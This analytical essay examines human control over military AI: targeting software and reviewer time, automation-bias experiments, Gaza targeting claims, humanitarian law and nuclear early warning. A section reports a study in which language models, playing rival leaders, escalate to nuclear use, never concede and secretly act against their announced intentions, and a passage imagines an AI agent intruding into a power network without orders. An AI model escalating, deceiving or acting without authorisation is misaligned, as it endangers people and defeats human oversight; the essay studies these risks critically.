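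Iran's missile and drone launches fell steeply after the first four days of the war, and Israel's military reported on day 16 that 70 per cent of the ballistic missile launchers were out of action. That fits the argument about fleeting targets. But CSIS's review of the air campaign offers other possible reasons for the fall, including the loss of Iranian commanders and a decision to save ammunition, and nobody has published an estimate of how much Maven contributed. The argument also doesn't cover targets such as factories, which will normally still be there after another day of checking, and the White House total included 1,450 sites belonging to Iran's industrial base.

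Missile defence is the clearest case for automation, because a crew may have minutes or less to stop an incoming missile and is shooting at a weapon, not a person. Several governments have announced air defences that can detect, track and intercept threats autonomously, according to UNRIC, which grants that they may save lives but warns of escalation when machines on both sides react to each other. People can set the rules for such a system in advance and supervise it. These are good reasons to automate interception, but they have little bearing on how long an officer should take to decide whether to strike a building.

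The third argument is that the enemy will move faster. Cooper said that AI helps American leaders decide before their opponents can react. Ross Coffman, a retired general, told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran want to replace human decisions altogether, and gave the example of a gun that fires when it detects movement. If they do, a slower army could lose soldiers while it deliberates. But if both sides speed up, the advantage may disappear, and both will have less time to notice mistakes.

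Fast targeting also has to serve some purpose. Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and few oil tanker crews dared to pass through the Strait of Hormuz, as O'Connor reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Steven Feldstein, a former US diplomat, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The outcome shows that the number of targets is a poor measure of success, though it doesn't prove that fast targeting was useless, since wars go badly for many reasons.

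Supporters also say that AI makes strikes more accurate and lowers casualties. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no sign that Maven's early use in Somalia had reduced civilian harm. Today's system is far more capable, so this finding doesn't settle whether it could do better in a military that used the saved time to check targets.

In Iran there was probably time for a second review of targets. After the tenth day, aircraft were striking far fewer targets than Maven could reportedly process. Reviewers could have checked factories, depots and other fixed sites again while the aircraft were on the ground.

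## Whether a person who approves a strike is still making the decision

Giving a reviewer more time for each target helps only if the reviewer can use it to reach a different answer. An officer might spend half an hour on a proposed target and still have no way to tell whether the program is right, or no practical way to refuse. Geiss's remark about crowding out human decision-making makes most sense as a claim about that officer. On this reading, a person decides on a strike only if they could approve or refuse it for reasons of their own. Software can remove that ability when it proposes targets quickly, on grounds the person cannot inspect, in an organisation that expects approval. The officer still signs, but the result depends on the software and on whoever configured it.

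Relying on software does not by itself mean that the officer who approves a strike is no longer making the decision. Officers have always relied on reports they could not verify, such as an informant's tip or a colleague's reading of a photograph. The test is whether the officer would have stopped the strike if the proposal had been wrong, which researchers can partly measure.

### What a reviewer needs in order to refuse

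*The Race to Keep War Under Human Control* (Jaura, 2026), an opinion piece by a veteran journalist, lists five requirements for human control: knowledge of how the system works, a grasp of the surroundings, enough time, authority to abort, and clear legal responsibility. Legal responsibility differs from the other four because a person can be fully responsible in law for a decision they had no means of making well. In practice, someone reviewing a program's proposals needs time, an understanding of the system, evidence from other sources, and real power to say no.

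How much time a reviewer needs depends on the target. With 20 reviewers and 5,000 proposals a day, the 2.4 minutes available for each proposal might be enough for an isolated radar station, but not for an apartment block, where someone has to find out who lives there now.

**Understanding** the system means knowing what kinds of mistake it makes and when. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the automated tracking and identification functions of US Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to three deaths. The units' established practice was to default to the automated settings. A crew that doesn't know when such a system mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile can't tell which of its warnings to doubt.

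The bombing of the school in Minab shows why a reviewer needs independent evidence. A reviewer who spent an hour rereading the outdated American records would have found nothing wrong with them, and a second program using the same database would have given the same result as the first.

The **power to refuse** does not guarantee a better outcome. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, who had the authority to overrule the system, did so under extreme stress and relied on their own mistaken judgment.

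The opposite problem is harder to see because a refusal that never happened leaves no record. Suppose a commander wants 300 targets by evening, and the software requires a written reason for each rejection but only a click for each approval. The reviewer is free to refuse, but every refusal takes time and invites questions. Kahn and her co-authors warn that standard procedures could also call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants. In that case the senior officers who wrote the procedures would be at fault, and training reviewers to be sceptical would do little good.

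### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to follow wrong advice or to miss something because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a program's advice even when it is better than human judgment.

In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment in a military setting, surveying 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile with help from an adviser. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. The result suggests that a short introduction to AI could make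 a nervous user overconfident. But the participants were members of the public, and the study predates most people's experience of chatbots.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. Each participant learned to tell aircraft apart by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed rounds of either ten or seven seconds each, with some of the features partly or fully hidden. Participants first gave their own answer. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested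 or still in testing.

The main analysis covered AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check it. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 per cent), and the civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent). These totals include trials in which the AI was right. When the advice was wrong, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex.

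This is the best evidence that future officers need not give in easily to a machine. Kahn and her co-authors think West Point's training probably helps, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Nobody assigned people to West Point at random, the two surveys were three years apart, and the cadets were already much better at the task in practice, getting 77 per cent of answers right against 52 per cent. Knowledge of AI, as they measured it, did not significantly predict who followed bad advice.

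The cadets also responded more than the civilians to how the adviser was described. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when they were told it had been tested extensively and in 4.6 per cent when they were told it was still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. The researchers see this as well-calibrated trust, which it often would be in real life, since testing tends to improve a system. In the experiment, however, the label did not indicate whether a particular piece of advice was right. An officer who hears that a targeting program has passed its tests may likewise give too little scrutiny to a proposal that needs it.

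According to Kahn and colleagues, both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. That figure is probably too high. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of them, which makes roughly 520 trials, almost exactly the number analysed. So the count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, although the paper describes leaving those out. A cadet who identified a plane correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as having rejected correct advice. The same method would make the rates for following wrong advice too low, because a participant whose mistake the AI confirmed had no different answer to switch to.

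A more basic difference from a targeting headquarters is that the participants committed to an answer before they heard the machine's. An officer working through a list of proposals sees the program's answer first and may never form one independently. The cadets' results may therefore show how people behave with a useful safeguard already in place. The experiment also could not detect failures to act when a system stays silent, and it lasted a median of 12 minutes, so it reveals little about how people decide in the tenth hour of a shift.

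Better software may not solve the problem. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and her colleagues cite, found that people made more of these errors with automation that was consistently very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. After hundreds of correct proposals, checking the next one feels like wasted effort. A 2025 review that they also cite found that the most effective designs make users think critically about an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, so adding a paragraph of reasons to each proposed target could make these errors more common.

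### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The best-known claims that officers rubber-stamped a machine's proposals concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described two programs in +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Gospel proposed buildings to strike. Lavender rated how likely people were to be militants, and early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects. Abraham's sources said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the target was male. They said the army had authorised this use of Lavender's lists after a sample check found the program to be right about 90 per cent of the time.

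The Israeli military denied the central claims, saying it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues think the reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. They argue in a footnote, relying on a later *Washington Post* investigation, that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept under their rules of engagement. They don't examine the dispute further, so the footnote is weak grounds for rejecting testimony from people who said they had done the work.

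If analysts gave each name 20 seconds, their individual approvals involved little judgment. If commanders set the threshold, the real decision was theirs, and it was a grave one, but it concerned how much uncertainty to accept across a whole list. They could make it without reviewing anyone on the list.

*Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, by the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, notes that outsiders know little about how often officers reject AI-generated recommendations or whether officers understand how the systems produce those recommendations. Rejection figures would help but would be easy to misread.

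Suppose a program makes 1,000 proposals and 100 are wrong, which is the error rate Abraham reported. If reviewers reject no correct proposals, one who catches half of the mistakes approves 950 proposals, including 50 wrong ones. One who catches a tenth of the mistakes approves 990, including 90 wrong ones. Both approve nearly everything. A perfect reviewer would also approve 990 if the program had made only ten mistakes.

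An army would have to investigate a sample of approved targets afterwards to tell good reviewers from bad ones. It could also insert known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch, as airport security services do with images of weapons. Wrong rejections matter too. If a reviewer who catches 50 mistakes also turns down 200 correct proposals, a commander will want to know whether any of those 200 were launchers that fired the next morning.

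### What the law asks of the person who decides

International humanitarian law requires whoever approves an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, but it doesn't require certainty. If they are unsure whether a person is a civilian, they must presume that the person is. They must also take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm. They may not attack even a military target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Nor may they attack people who are surrendering, captured or defenceless because of wounds.

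On 3 July 2026, UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026) announced a tool for working through these duties. The tool, *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), contains 43 fictional military situations in which a force might use lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Some involve a conflict between two invented states, Alpha and Beta, and the rest involve a conflict between Alpha and the Delta Armed Group. Each situation includes legal questions that are deliberately left unanswered. The compendium was written for autonomous weapons, but the same duties bind an officer who approves a program's proposal, so the situations can also test that officer's role.

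In one of them, Alpha has reports that three commercial trucks are carrying the armed group's ammunition through mountains where civilians use the same roads. In the harder version, surveillance finds three vehicles that match the description but can't confirm what they are carrying. A program could give these trucks a high score because their number, type and route fit the reports. The officer needs to know that the score measures how well the trucks match the description, and that nobody has seen any ammunition. Another drone pass might show what they are carrying, but the weather is getting worse.

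What counts as feasible depends partly on how much time there is. If the trucks are about to disappear into a valley, an officer can reasonably say that there were only two minutes. That excuse is much weaker when there were only two minutes because the headquarters chose to process 5,000 proposals that day.

In another scenario, a senior commander of the armed group has just got into a civilian vehicle in a small convoy, and Alpha will soon lose sight of it. There may be decoys, several cars could be the right one, and traffic comes and goes. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask how confident a system must be before it classifies a person or vehicle as a target, and how to make sure the judgment about civilian harm still holds immediately before the strike. Software may be able to count the cars nearby, but it can't settle whether killing the commander is worth the lives of the other passengers,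 because the law provides no formula for weighing one against the other. An approval given while the road was empty may also be out of date once a bus pulls up alongside.

The Kappa Dam scenario shows that a program can identify a target correctly and still propose an unlawful strike. Beta has put a command post inside the dam and a mobile air-defence missile system on top of it. Civilian workers are keeping the power station running, and damage to the dam could flood the land downstream. A program that marks the missile system as military is correct, but the officer still has to consider the workers, the flood risk and the power supply. If "wrong" means misidentified, the 100 wrong proposals in the earlier calculation are only part of what a reviewer has to catch.

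### American policy and the Red Cross

Persi Paoli and colleagues also ask whether an autonomous weapon would be at least as reliable, in legal terms, as another weapon used for the same purpose. Supporters of military AI have good reason to make that comparison. As Jaura concedes, human soldiers make mistakes out of fear and anger, and a drone that can break off its attack when civilians appear may be safer than an artillery shell. Software that sorts routine footage can also give analysts more time for difficult cases.

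Better software could make up for worse reviewing. Suppose an older method produced 200 wrong proposals in 1,000 and a careful reviewer caught half of them, leaving 100. If a new program produces only 50 and a careless reviewer catches five, 45 get through. There are fewer wrongful strikes, even though human judgment has almost disappeared from the process. No army has published its error rates, so it is unknown whether any is in this position. A lower error rate also wouldn't resolve the moral objection to machines choosing whom to kill.

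Some defenders of autonomous weapons reject the idea that a person should be involved at every step. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence commentary website, argues that talk of humans "in the loop" implies continuous oversight that even existing conventional weapons lack. It proposes emphasizing the judgment a person exercises before deploying a weapon. Many weapons do lack continuous oversight; a crew that fires an unguided shell, for example, can't call it back. But the crew knows where it aimed the shell, whereas a commander who releases a weapon to search for targets must predict what it will find.

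American policy takes a similar view. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a version from 2012. According to the Department of Defense, it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Weapons must also be shown to work under realistic conditions, and the people who use them must follow the law of war. The directive bans no type of autonomous weapon, as the article in War on the Rocks points out. Nor does it require a person to select every target, even if commanders promise this for a particular campaign.

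That directive may have been replaced. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and to review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, and the 2023 text is the latest confirmed version.

"Appropriate" is a deliberately flexible word that can cover both the automatic interception of missiles and a long review of a single building. States in the UN talks on autonomous weapons accepted in 2019 that the right kind of human involvement depends on the circumstances. But the word sets no minimum, so a headquarters that allows 72 seconds for each target could call that appropriate. America's allies don't all use the same wording. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, counts three policy formulas among Australia's coalition partners, all based on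 the same body of law.

The directive is also a poor fit for targeting software. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the directive's categories depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that it has no specific testing protocols for AI. CSIS's analysis proposes treating the software that runs the targeting cycle as a weapon system in its own right. The Senate Armed Services Committee's June draft of the defence bill would instead require "appropriate levels of human judgment" for military AI as well as autonomous weapons, and would add "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill would extend the principle to programs like Maven, but it still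 would not specify how long a review should take.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants firmer limits. It calls for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on any designed or used "to attack humans directly", in a position paper updated in March 2026 and quoted by Persi Paoli and colleagues. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends restricting how long, where and on what scale they operate, and using them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. Jaura adds that the ICRC would let them target only objects that are military by nature, such as warships or radars.

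Both the ICRC and the American directive would let a weapon strike some targets without a separate human approval for each, relying instead on a commander's earlier judgment. The ICRC would add conditions that make that judgment more likely to hold. If a drone hunts only tanks, for 20 minutes, in a valley without civilians, little can change after launch that would make the attack unlawful. The directive lets commanders and reviewers decide whether such limits are necessary. The two differ most over drones sent to find and kill a particular person, which the ICRC would ban and the directive would not rule out.

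The ICRC's proposed limits apply to autonomous weapons, so they don't cover an officer who approves names from a software-generated list. The law still requires that officer to verify targets, take precautions and weigh civilian harm, but it sets no minimum time for doing so.

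## AI, nuclear decisions and agreements between the major powers

A president who hears that nuclear missiles are on their way has only minutes to decide whether to fire back before they land, while an officer reviewing a building for attack can usually postpone the strike. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may need only 10 to 15. Satellites detect a launch within a minute or so, but officers then have to assess the signal, reach the president and explain the options, and an order to fire back takes more minutes to carry out. Public estimates commonly put the president's time to choose at less than ten minutes, and Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs of having six.

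The deadline applies only if a leader wants to launch land-based missiles before enemy warheads destroy them. Submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike, so a president could also wait until explosions confirmed the warning. But Washington and Moscow have long kept the option of launching before impact. Geiss said in October that the margin for human judgment was narrowing "including in the nuclear domain", where it was already very small.

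### How AI could affect a decision it does not make

AI could most directly affect a nuclear decision through early warning. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine, and ground radars pick up the missile some minutes later, once it rises above their horizon. An AI program could classify each flash and merge both kinds of data into one estimate, such as a 97 per cent probability of attack. If the estimate is wrong, the president still sees a precise number and has only minutes to question it.

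Errors in intelligence analysis take longer to do harm. Suppose a program compares weeks of submarine movements and intercepted messages and concludes that the enemy is preparing to attack. Nobody launches anything on that basis, but when an ambiguous alarm comes a few days later, the leader is readier to believe it. The Soviet Union had a similar system in the early 1980s. KGB officers abroad had orders to report possible signs of war preparations, such as lights burning late in ministries, even if they saw nothing alarming in them. In Moscow, a computer model weighed tens of thousands of military, economic and political factors to show whether the country was falling dangerously far behind.

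Software that protects communications could misidentify a broken satellite link as a cyberattack. A commander who believes the enemy is cutting links will suspect that missiles will come next, and will want permission to act while the remaining links still work.

A president normally chooses from options that staff have drawn up in advance. A program could revise them within minutes as enemy launchers move. The president would still choose, but if the program ranked options by the number of launchers destroyed, waiting would always rank last. Faster planning also removes an ordinary reason for delay, since aides can ask for a decision as soon as the options are ready.

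A leader or an aide could also ask a language model what the other side is likely to do next. A wrong answer would still be fluently written, and they could not use radar to check it.

Fast conventional warfare can create a nuclear crisis even if no nuclear system uses AI. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. If targeting software proposed a DF-26 launcher for an ordinary air strike and a hurried officer approved it, Beijing would have to decide whether an attack on its nuclear forces had begun. In *AI in military decision-making*, an essay for the Global Challenges Foundation, Garcia warns that leaders in such a crisis may feel compelled to authorise pre-emptive responses before they fully understand the situation.

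### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was monitoring the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites from a bunker south of Moscow. The system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more, and rated the information highly reliable. Relations between the two countries were very bad, because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board earlier that month. Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real, and he could not launch anything himself. His superiors would have passed a warning up towards the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov.

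Petrov reported a false alarm. In later interviews he said that an American first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, and that he did not fully trust such a new system. Ground radar showed nothing, although real missiles would not have been visible to it for some minutes. He also said he had been far from certain. No missiles arrived, and investigators concluded that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

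Most of this story rests on Petrov's own account, and nobody knows how close the alarm came to causing a war. His superiors might well have waited for the radar too. Still, Petrov had what a reviewer needs in order to refuse: a few minutes, knowledge of how the system could fail, a second source of evidence and the authority to report his own view.

An invented example shows why his doubts were reasonable. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any night is 1 in 100,000, and the satellites detect 99 per cent of real attacks but raise a false alarm on one night in 1,000. Only about 1 per cent of alarms would then be real. If AI cut false alarms to one night in 10,000, about 9 per cent of alarms would be real, so most would still be false. False alarms would also come about once in 27 years instead of once in three, so the officer on duty would probably never have seen one and would find it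 harder to believe that the system was failing.

A second sensor helps much more. If the radar is as accurate as the satellites and its false alarms have unrelated causes, both would give false alarms on the same night only about once in a million nights. An alarm from both would be real about nine times in ten. But these odds no longer hold if one program processes both feeds, because a single fault could then produce both alarms.

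A modern classifier trained on years of cloud reflections might never have raised the alarm of 1983. But it would be least reliable in situations its developers had not foreseen. They also have no recordings of a real nuclear attack, so they would have to train it on missile tests and simulations.

### What is known about actual use

Little public information exists about AI in nuclear systems. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that AI could help commanders handle data and decide faster, but that it must never make the decisions for them. He was describing an aim, and the details of American warning and command software are secret. Russia inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system for passing on launch orders if an attack had destroyed the leadership. According to most accounts, a small crew has to take the last step. Perimeter dates from the 1980s,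 so it shows an interest in automation rather than the use of modern AI. Even less is public about China's systems.

Governments also have reasons not to be candid about automation. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. A government might therefore exaggerate its automation to deter an enemy, or play it down to reassure an ally.

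### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Payne, of King's College London, mainly studied how language models behave in a nuclear crisis. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two players acted as the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers loosely based on those of the Cold War. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources and fear of a first strike.

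Each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models received only descriptions of them, not the numbers Payne used to rank them. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident or an unauthorised act, and only the affected model was told.

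In every game, at least one side made nuclear threats or raised its nuclear alert. The table gives the share of games in which each model went further. Tactical weapons are meant for the battlefield, while strategic strikes would hit the enemy's homeland.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
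| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages in the last column are consistent with 14 appearances for each model, so the column represents only three cases. The accident rule caused both of GPT-5.2's cases. The model had chosen a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the simulation raised both to all-out war, although three of the paper's footnotes describe GPT-5.2 as choosing all-out war. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, by the fourth turn of the first-strike scenario.

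In roughly 650 choices, the models never picked any of the eight options that were concessions of some kind. The mildest option they picked was a return to the starting position, which they chose 45 times.

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most when a game had a deadline. Against the other models, it lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of eight that ended on a fixed turn. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline and in 17 per cent of the others. Payne's deadlines limited the number of turns and not the time the models had to think, so they were unlike the deadline facing a president with six minutes to decide. A fixed last turn also encourages desperate moves by a losing player, who has nothing to protect after the game ends. Payne acknowledges that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so the study can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of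 the scenario's story.

The games also leave out the human decision-maker. The models acted as heads of state, whereas a government would more plausibly ask a model for a summary or advice and could ignore the answer. Models played only against models, so nobody can directly compare these rates with what people would do in the same scenarios. Players who know that nobody can die may escalate more freely, as people do in board games. Twenty-one games is also a small sample, especially since a model's behaviour can change with its instructions or between versions.

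Payne cites two earlier studies with similar findings. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several models tended to escalate in simpler conflicts, and Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China.

The lack of concessions is the most useful warning for anyone who wants to use a model as an adviser. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 ended partly because John F. Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, and a president whose adviser never proposed such a trade would have to think of it alone.

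### How better analysis could give leaders more time

Supporters of AI in warning and intelligence can also cite the Cuban missile crisis. An American spy plane photographed the Soviet missile sites in Cuba on 14 October, and analysts identified them the next day. Kennedy then had almost a week to deliberate before he announced the discovery on 22 October. Software that searches satellite images every day might find such preparations earlier and give leaders days to think instead of minutes.

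AI could also expose false alarms. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live computers of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, and its screens showed a large Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of one. A program could run that check in seconds, which would leave people more of the available time to decide.

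Military procedures would determine whether the president got that time. Officers could use the saved minutes to wait for radar confirmation, or they could ask for a decision sooner. Garcia warns that AI in early warning, intelligence and missile defence could threaten nuclear forces and lower the threshold for using them. If software can find hidden launchers, their owner may fear losing them in a first strike and plan to fire at the first warning. That country would then have less time to decide while its rival had more, and a mistake by either could start a war.

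The case for AI is therefore strongest for software that checks an alarm against raw data from separate sensors, and much weaker for software that gives leaders a single score in place of that data.

### What the nuclear powers have promised

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House. In a 2022 paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise to keep people in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use.

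The word "informing" extends that promise to the warnings and intelligence a leader receives. The Lima statement covers only the decision itself, so a false alarm like Petrov's would fall outside it. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea joined neither statement. Neither statement is legally binding or provides for inspections, and neither rules out AI in warning systems as long as people remain involved.

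UN member states have agreed more widely on military AI in general than on its use in nuclear command. Garcia reports that in November 2024, 165 states voted for a general resolution on AI in the military domain and two voted against. A year later the General Assembly's First Committee passed a text on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia, which have the largest nuclear arsenals, both voted against it, although General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding.

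### The alert channel between Washington and Beijing

The American proposal that Geiss mentioned in October came from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary. He announced it on 20 September 2026, after talks in New York with Vice Premier He Lifeng. In *Bessent*, an Associated Press report, Sedensky (2026) describes it as a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent left chip export controls out of the proposal. At first China's state news agency said only that the two men had discussed AI-related issues.

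China accepted within a week. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), published on 26 September after Xi's state visit to Washington, lists an agreement to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House announced the same two steps but called the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. UN News and the Associated Press both described the channel as a proposal when they reported Geiss's briefing on 20 October, more than three weeks after both governments had agreed to it.

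The United States and China had not yet opened the channel. On 10 November Bessent still described it as something the new dialogue would create, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). By the end of the month there was no public sign that it was working, and neither government had published a definition of an incident.

The plan seems aimed at AI models that misbehave. It would let either government alert the other to a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's network without orders, for example, a quick call might stop Beijing from treating the intrusion as an attack. The channel would help less with a missile alarm, because a leader with six minutes to decide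 can't safely rely on a denial from the suspected attacker.

A 1971 agreement is more relevant to the nuclear problem. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately if their missile-warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference. A similar clause with China could require notification when a warning program begins to malfunction, before it produces an alarm.

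Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first wording would cover a drone choosing a single truck, but the second might not. An officer who approves each target after 72 seconds would arguably satisfy both. The quoted remarks do not mention nuclear weapons, though a nuclear launch would surely count as a major military action.

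EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting, but that the account describes no specific safety mechanism. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

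Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussed nuclear arms in Shenzhen at their first three-way talks, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026). They pledged a dialogue on nuclear risks but made no new arms-control agreement, EconoTimes reported.

### Geiss in Beijing and in New York

Geiss had called for talks between the two countries almost three months before Bessent's proposal. In the lecture at Tsinghua University, probably on Tuesday 30 June, he said there was pressure for more countries to acquire weapons and too little discussion of nuclear arms among the superpowers. He said that with AI also "destabilising the entire system", this was "just not a good mix". Yang reported that Geiss considered a global convention on military AI unrealistic in the current political climate. But Geiss listed three principles on which countries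 broadly agreed: humanitarian law applies to AI weapons, people must keep control over the use of force, and AI should remain strictly excluded from nuclear command and control.

The third principle goes further than anything the nuclear powers have promised together. Nuclear command and control includes sensors and communications, and the 2022 and 2024 statements do not rule out AI in either. Cotton openly expressed interest in using it there. Yang was paraphrasing, so Geiss may have meant only the launch decision. If he meant the whole system, the 2025 vote is evidence that Washington and Moscow do not agree with him.

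Geiss said he wished the United States and China would take up his idea of a moratorium on crossing technical thresholds set by scientists. Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese senior colonel who spoke at the same event, also wanted the two countries to lead in making rules instead of waiting for Europe.

Some thresholds for nuclear systems would be fairly easy to name. States could agree, for example, never to let software raise the alert level of their forces, or never to give a leader a computed probability of attack without the sensor data behind it. Checking compliance would be much harder. Satellite images can reveal missile silos but not the software running in a bunker, and no government is likely to let a rival inspect its warning system.

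Geiss sounded more hopeful in October, partly because the treaty he described as gaining support would cover only autonomous weapons, a narrower subject than the convention on military AI in general that he had dismissed in Beijing. He also had some cause for encouragement, since Washington and Beijing had agreed in September to a regular dialogue on AI, though not to a moratorium. In New York he still called rivalry between the powers a serious obstacle. A month after the briefing, Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, which supports Geiss's earlier judgment about a convention.

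## The projects UNIDIR launched that week

UNIDIR presented five projects in October 2026: a forum, a lexicon, guidelines for governments, work on misuse by armed groups, and a framework of responsible behaviour for companies. Unlike a convention on military AI, they did not need the consent of the United States, Russia or China, because none of them obliges a government or a company to do anything. The company framework comes closest to addressing the problem Geiss described, since he argued that engineers determine much of a weapon's behaviour long before an officer uses it.

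### The centre and its money

All five projects belong to the Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, which UNIDIR opened in Geneva on 17 June 2026 as the umbrella for its AI work. In the launch interview published by UNIDIR, Geiss said arms control diplomats, human rights officials and development agencies were all working on AI governance, and the problem was that they did so in separate processes that rarely connected. Geiss wanted better coordination between them but said the goal was not a single framework.

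UNIDIR's page on the centre lists a wide range of topics: autonomous weapons, command and control, compliance with international law, peace operations, disinformation, weapons of mass destruction, technical standards and data governance. The same page names eight team members besides Geiss, including a research assistant, a fellow and a recent graduate. A team that small can write studies and convene meetings, but it could not monitor how armies use AI, even if governments allowed it to.

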